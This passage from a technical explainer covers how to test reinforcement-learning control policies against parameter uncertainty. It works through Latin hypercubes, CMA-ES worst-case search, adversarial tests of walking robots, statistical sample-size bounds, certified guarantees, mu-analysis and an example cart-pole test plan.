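The design may leave some combinations of three parameter values untested. For example, no run in the table combines a heavy cart, a heavy pole and strong gravity. A harmful pair can also go unnoticed if another change in the same run offsets it, just as halving the gain offset a quadrupled delay in the earlier example. Because every run contains 15 pairs, a failure does not show which pair caused it.

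Covering designs with two values per parameter test only the ends of the ranges. A space-filling sample spreads its points through the interior as well. One common type, the Latin hypercube, divides each range into n equal slices and places n points so that each slice of each parameter contains exactly one. Here is a five-point sample for the two gains of the spinning satellite, between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal:

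| First gain | Second gain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1.32 | unstable |
| 0.84 | 1.00 | stable |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | stable |
| 1.16 | 1.16 | stable |
| 1.32 | 0.84 | unstable |

The five Latin hypercube tests find two failures, whereas sweeps of the satellite find none, however many values they use. Some Latin hypercubes miss the failures too. For example, setting both gains to 0.68, then both to 0.84, and so on also uses each slice once, but all five loops are stable. Testers therefore often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest two points are farthest apart.

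A combination of changes is useful only if the altered task is still possible and still the same task. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) set conditions for this when testing vision-language-action policies. They say the changes should be realistic, few enough to test, and strong enough to matter without making every policy score zero. They accept a value only if it actually alters the intended property in the simulator, leaves the task executable, and preserves the instruction, goal and success criteria.

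These checks left 268 values of 33 attributes, such as camera position and noise in the robot's actions. Xiao and colleagues tested each value alone on 18 scenarios with two reference policies. They used the results to choose 7 and then 15 combinations, of which they kept three, with two, four and eight changes. On a scale where 100 means no loss of performance, 12 policies averaged 16.5, 8.5 and 2.9 on these three combinations, respectively.

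These averages do not describe typical combinations, because the team favoured those that harmed both reference policies most without reducing both to zero. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the low scores, since the team recorded 50 successful demonstrations for each of 45 scenarios in which all 12 policies had failed under combined changes.

The selection also depends on how much harm each value does alone. On the satellite, no single gain error causes instability, so a tester using a pass-or-fail score would have no reason to pair a high gain with a low one, whereas a pairwise design includes that pair regardless of the scores.

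### Worst-case search

An optimiser uses the returns from plants it has already tried to decide which to try next. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* builds such a search into a training method called IWOCS, or incremental worst-case search. The method trains a policy, finds the plant on which it does worst, trains another policy on that plant, combines the policies and searches again. A tester needs only the search, which uses an optimiser called CMA-ES:

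1. Draw a population of parameter vectors from a normal distribution.
2. Run the frozen policy on each plant and rank the plants by return.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the plants with the lowest returns, and stretch it in the directions where they lie.
4. Draw a new population and repeat.

Each CMA-ES search in IWOCS tries 600 plants, in six rounds of 100. The ten-value grid described earlier needs 100 plants for two parameters and a million for six, so CMA-ES tries fewer plants than the grid only when there are more than two parameters.

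The researchers also trained with a grid search instead of CMA-ES. They scored the final policies by their worst return on a uniform grid, scaled so that TD3 scored 0 and M2TD3 scored 1. Averaged over 11 tests with two or three uncertain parameters, the grid version scored 2.04 and the CMA-ES version 1.88. The gap is small compared with the variation between seeds, and scoring on a grid may favour the version trained with grid search. A more direct test would run both searches on the same frozen policy and compare the lowest returns they find.

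The published lists of worst plants support the earlier doubts about corner tests. For Hopper, with friction between 0.1 and 3.0, the worst plant found had the lightest torso but a friction of 2.13. The lists also show that the search missed part of the range. All the listed values lie on a grid that starts at the lower limit and rises in steps of a tenth of the range, so the highest friction tried for HalfCheetah was 3.61, although the range extends to 4.0. In the first HalfCheetah search with two uncertain parameters, the worst friction was 3.61, so a worse plant may well exist at a higher friction.

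IWOCS did poorly on Ant, the four-legged robot. With two uncertain parameters, the CMA-ES version scored −0.27 ± 0.44 and the grid version 0.27 ± 0.36, both well below M2TD3. The researchers suspect that extreme parameter values made the robot's movement chaotic and the optimisation very noisy. In this test, the mass of one front leg ranged from 0.01 to 3.0, up to 75 times its nominal value of 0.04.

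As in a sweep, noise biases the lowest return downwards, and the bias grows with the number of plants tested. If a controller performs equally well on 600 plants and each gets one episode with normally distributed noise, the lowest return will typically be about three standard deviations below the average, and the optimiser may report an unlucky episode as a dangerous plant. Rerunning the lowest-scoring plants with new random starts shows which ones still give low returns.

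A flat return causes a different problem. If a cart-pole policy earns 500 on nearly every plant, the optimiser can't tell which plants are close to failure. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, replace the return with a measure of how close a run comes to breaking a requirement. In one of their examples, a car must keep its sideways position y and speed v within limits C₁ and C₂. The margin of a run is

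ρ = min over t of min(C₁ − |y_t|, C₂ − |v_t|).

A negative margin means the car broke a limit. A similar margin for the cart-pole would distinguish a pole that nearly falls from one that stays upright.

Zhang and colleagues call their method tolerance falsification. For each altered plant, an inner search looks for the run with the lowest margin. An outer search looks for the smallest parameter change that makes this margin negative, because small errors are more likely in practice than large ones. On the satellite, such a search should end near a pair of 10 per cent errors in opposite directions, the smallest pair that makes the loop unstable.

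When there are many parameters, random tests rarely examine plants whose parameters are all close to their nominal values. If six errors are independent and uniform over their ranges, the chance that all of them are below 30 per cent of their limits is 0.3⁶, or 0.07 per cent. A search for the smallest failing change concentrates on these plants.

In the car example, a learned controller stayed within its limits on the nominal car but crossed a boundary when the strengths of both its steering and speed commands were altered. The two changes were not tested separately, so the example doesn't show whether a sweep would have missed the failure. On the team's benchmark problems, the method found small changes that caused violations. Whether a change is small depends on its units, so a tester should first scale each change by its plausible range.

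### Adversarial tests of walking robots

When disturbances vary during a run, the search has to cover whole sequences of disturbances. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to make a four-legged ANYmal robot fall. One of the policies they attacked had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. An adversary observes the robot's state and chooses false orientation readings, velocity commands or external forces, but does not change the robot's mass or friction.

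The adversary loses reward for every step the robot stays up and gains reward for tilting it, shaking it or driving its joints past their torque limits. Shi and colleagues did not simply reverse the robot's own reward, because a robot can track its commanded speed badly without being in danger of falling. They also penalised adversaries whose output could change abruptly, because unrestricted ones tended to jump between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

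The policy from the underground competition fell even on flat ground after a sequence of small disturbances. Random tests can miss such failures because the timing matters. If a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each in the right quarter of all possible directions, random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. Shi and colleagues compared their adversary with four standard tests that use random pushes or impacts.

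One round of testing is not enough, because success against the adversary used in training is weak evidence of general robustness. In a simpler experiment, a robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second while an adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but could push sideways in only one direction. The robot fell. After further training against these pushes, a new adversary that could push to both sides made it fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first adversary could not.

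In every search in this section, a failure is conclusive once the tester has reproduced it, but finding none proves nothing about the plants and sequences the tester did not try.

### How many random draws?

Random sampling can give a guarantee that a search cannot. Draw each plant independently from a fixed probability distribution, give it a random start, and run the policy for one episode. Let p be the unknown probability that such an episode fails. The chance that n episodes all succeed is

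(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability of failure on each draw, p, were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299, that is 0.0495. A tester who sees no failure in 299 draws can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent. With 298 draws the chance is slightly above 5 per cent, so 299 is the smallest number that works.

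The number of draws needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 draws. A limit of 1 per cent takes 299, or 473 if the tester allows one failure. The number of parameters does not affect the calculation, so ten parameters need no more draws than two.

The bound is valid only if the tester fixes the number of draws and the policy in advance. It no longer holds if the tester keeps drawing until a long enough run of successes appears, or retrains the policy on the failures and tests it again on the same draws.

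The bound limits how often the policy fails but doesn't limit how severe the failures are. Suppose a cart-pole policy fails only when all six parameters are in the most harmful quarter of their ranges. With independent uniform draws, this happens on average once in 4,096 episodes, and 299 draws have only a 7 per cent chance of including such a plant. If the failure region includes the corner, a corner test always finds the failure.

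The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the draws. Real errors may occur together more often than they would in independent draws. If no combination is more than ten times as likely on the real machines as in the test, the real failure probability is at most ten times the tested one, so a bound of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent.

### From failure rates to guaranteed performance

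The same argument works for performance. Suppose a tester knows the exact expected return on each of 299 randomly drawn plants. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance that another plant drawn the same way has an expected return below the lowest of these is at most 1 per cent. In practice the tester has only a limited number of noisy runs per plant, so the lowest expected return is uncertain.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) account for both kinds of uncertainty. In most of their benchmarks, they trained a policy on 300 sampled environments and kept another 300 for verification. From simulated runs in each verification environment, they estimated a range for every transition probability and calculated a lower limit on the policy's performance that was valid with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The lowest of the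 300 limits became the guaranteed performance.

If all 300 performances were known exactly, the chance of falling below the lowest would be at most 1.5 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. A few of the estimated limits could be wrong, so the theorem allows for some invalid ones, which raises the risk limit to 2.7 per cent. In three benchmarks, performance was the probability of reaching a target safely:

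| Benchmark | Uncertain parameters | Guaranteed performance | Lowest true performance in the sample | Risk limit | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 15 | 0.7100 | 0.7110 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2 | 0.5900 | 0.5949 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 2 | 0.7767 | 0.7854 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The drone and the vehicle have the same risk limit because both tests used 300 environments, even though the drone has 15 uncertain parameters and the vehicle has two. A benchmark based on the Firewire communication protocol used only 150 environments and had a limit of 5.5 per cent. The measured risk in all six benchmarks was between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, so the limits were conservative.

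One unusually bad environment can lower the whole guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the user ignore the worst few and accept a higher risk. Ignoring ten of the 300 raises the risk limit to 7.5 per cent. For the drone, the measured risk also rose, to 5.7 per cent.

These benchmarks have a finite number of states, from 7 to about 81,000, whereas a robot's positions and speeds vary continuously. The theorem can still apply to a robot simulator if the tester has a valid lower limit on performance for each plant, for example from repeated episodes with bounded returns. Like the simpler bound, the theorem assumes that future plants come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

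### What μ-analysis proves

Sampling always leaves some risk of missing a failure. The μ-analysis that Bates and colleagues applied to the Harrier can cover every combination of errors up to a certain size if the model is linear. It searches for the smallest simultaneous errors that make the loop unstable, and the structured singular value μ is the inverse of their size.

The satellite is simple enough to solve by hand. Measure the size of a pair of gain errors by the larger of the two. The smallest harmful errors are equal and opposite, so δ₁ = δ and δ₂ = −δ. The last coefficient of the characteristic polynomial is then 1 − 101δ², which reaches zero at

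δ = 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995.

So μ is √101, or about 10.05, and the loop is stable whenever both gain errors are below 9.95 per cent.

With many parameters, μ is hard to calculate exactly, so programs usually compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound proves that the model stays stable for all errors smaller than the bound's inverse. The lower bound comes with a specific set of errors that makes the model unstable.

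A learned policy is not linear, so the tester has to approximate it near a balance point. Kim (2022), in *Improved Robustness Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Embedded Control Systems*, did this for a policy trained with DDPG to hold a pendulum upright using up to 2 newton-metres of torque. Kim varied the pendulum's mass and length together.

The difficulty is that the balance point moves. At rest, the policy's torque must cancel gravity:

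u(θ) = −m·g·ℓ·sin θ,

where θ is the lean, m the mass and ℓ the length. A learned policy may not give exactly zero torque when the pendulum is upright, so the pendulum can come to rest at a slight lean. Changing its mass or length changes this lean, and the policy may react more or less strongly there. The usual method ignores the shift and keeps using the policy's response at the old balance point. Kim's method adds an approximate correction. With nominal values of 2 kg and 1 metre, the results were very different:

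| Analysis | Smallest change that causes instability |
|---|---|
| Usual linear model | none between 0.7 and 3 kg and 0.75 and 1.25 m |
| Kim's corrected model, exact limit | about 1.7 |
| Kim's corrected model, found by a sampling algorithm | about 1.9 |
| New linear model at each true balance point | about 0.2 |

The size of a change here is the larger of the mass error in kilograms and the length error in metres. A length error of 1.7 metres could give a 1-metre pendulum a negative length, so errors need sensible scales. Even the corrected model overstated the tolerable change more than eightfold. Kim attributes this mainly to abrupt changes in the policy's torque, which greatly shift the balance point. The sampling algorithm finds a change that destabilises the corrected model, so its result of 1.9 does not prove that smaller changes are safe.

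The figure of 0.2 also applies only to small movements around the balance point. With 2 newton-metres of torque, the policy can hold the 2 kg, 1-metre pendulum still only up to a lean of 5.9 degrees. At 3 kg and 1.25 metres, the limit is 3.1 degrees. A linear model without a torque limit does not capture this loss of control. A walking robot has no balance point, so an analyst would have to study a repeating gait instead.

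### A test plan for six parameters

Suppose a tester has one frozen cart-pole policy, six uncertain parameters and 10,000 episodes. The policy must keep the pole and cart within their limits for all 500 steps. The tester also records how close each run comes to those limits. One possible plan is:

| Step | Plants or schedules | Episodes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sweeps, 11 values each | 61 | 20 | 1,220 |
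| All corners | 64 | 20 | 1,280 |
| Latin hypercube | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| CMA-ES search, six rounds of 100 | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Repeats of the worst plants found | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Parameters that change during the run | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Independent random draws | 2,995 | 1 | 2,995 |

This comes to 9,995 episodes. The sweeps come first because their failures are the easiest to explain. Among the corners, the tester should start with the six from the pairwise design, which take 120 episodes and cover every pair of extremes. The Latin hypercube then tests the interior, and the optimiser starts from the worst plants found there.

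A search for parameter values that cause failure should minimise the system's margin to its limits rather than the return, since the return may be 500 almost everywhere and so give the search little guidance. Each failure it finds should be repeated from new random starts to separate dangerous plants from unlucky episodes. Tests that vary the parameters over time should include slow drifts, sudden jumps and rapid alternation between values that were safe when fixed.

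μ-analysis is missing from the plan because the standard cart-pole policy can only push left or right with a fixed force. Its output jumps from one to the other, so it has no slope at the balance point from which to build a linear model. A policy with a continuously adjustable force would allow the analysis, which needs no episodes if the tester has the equations of motion.

Before attributing a failure to the policy, the tester should check whether a new policy trained on that plant alone can succeed. If the policy caused the failure, the tester can retrain it or claim a smaller uncertainty set. A retrained policy has to go through the whole plan again.

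The tester should make the random draws last, after all changes to the policy, using the best available estimate of how the real parameters vary. If all 2,995 episodes succeed, the failure probability under that distribution is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If one fails, that upper limit rises to about 0.16 per cent. Either result applies only to this policy. Testing five policies from different training seeds would take about 50,000 episodes, or a little over eight minutes at the simulator speed assumed earlier.
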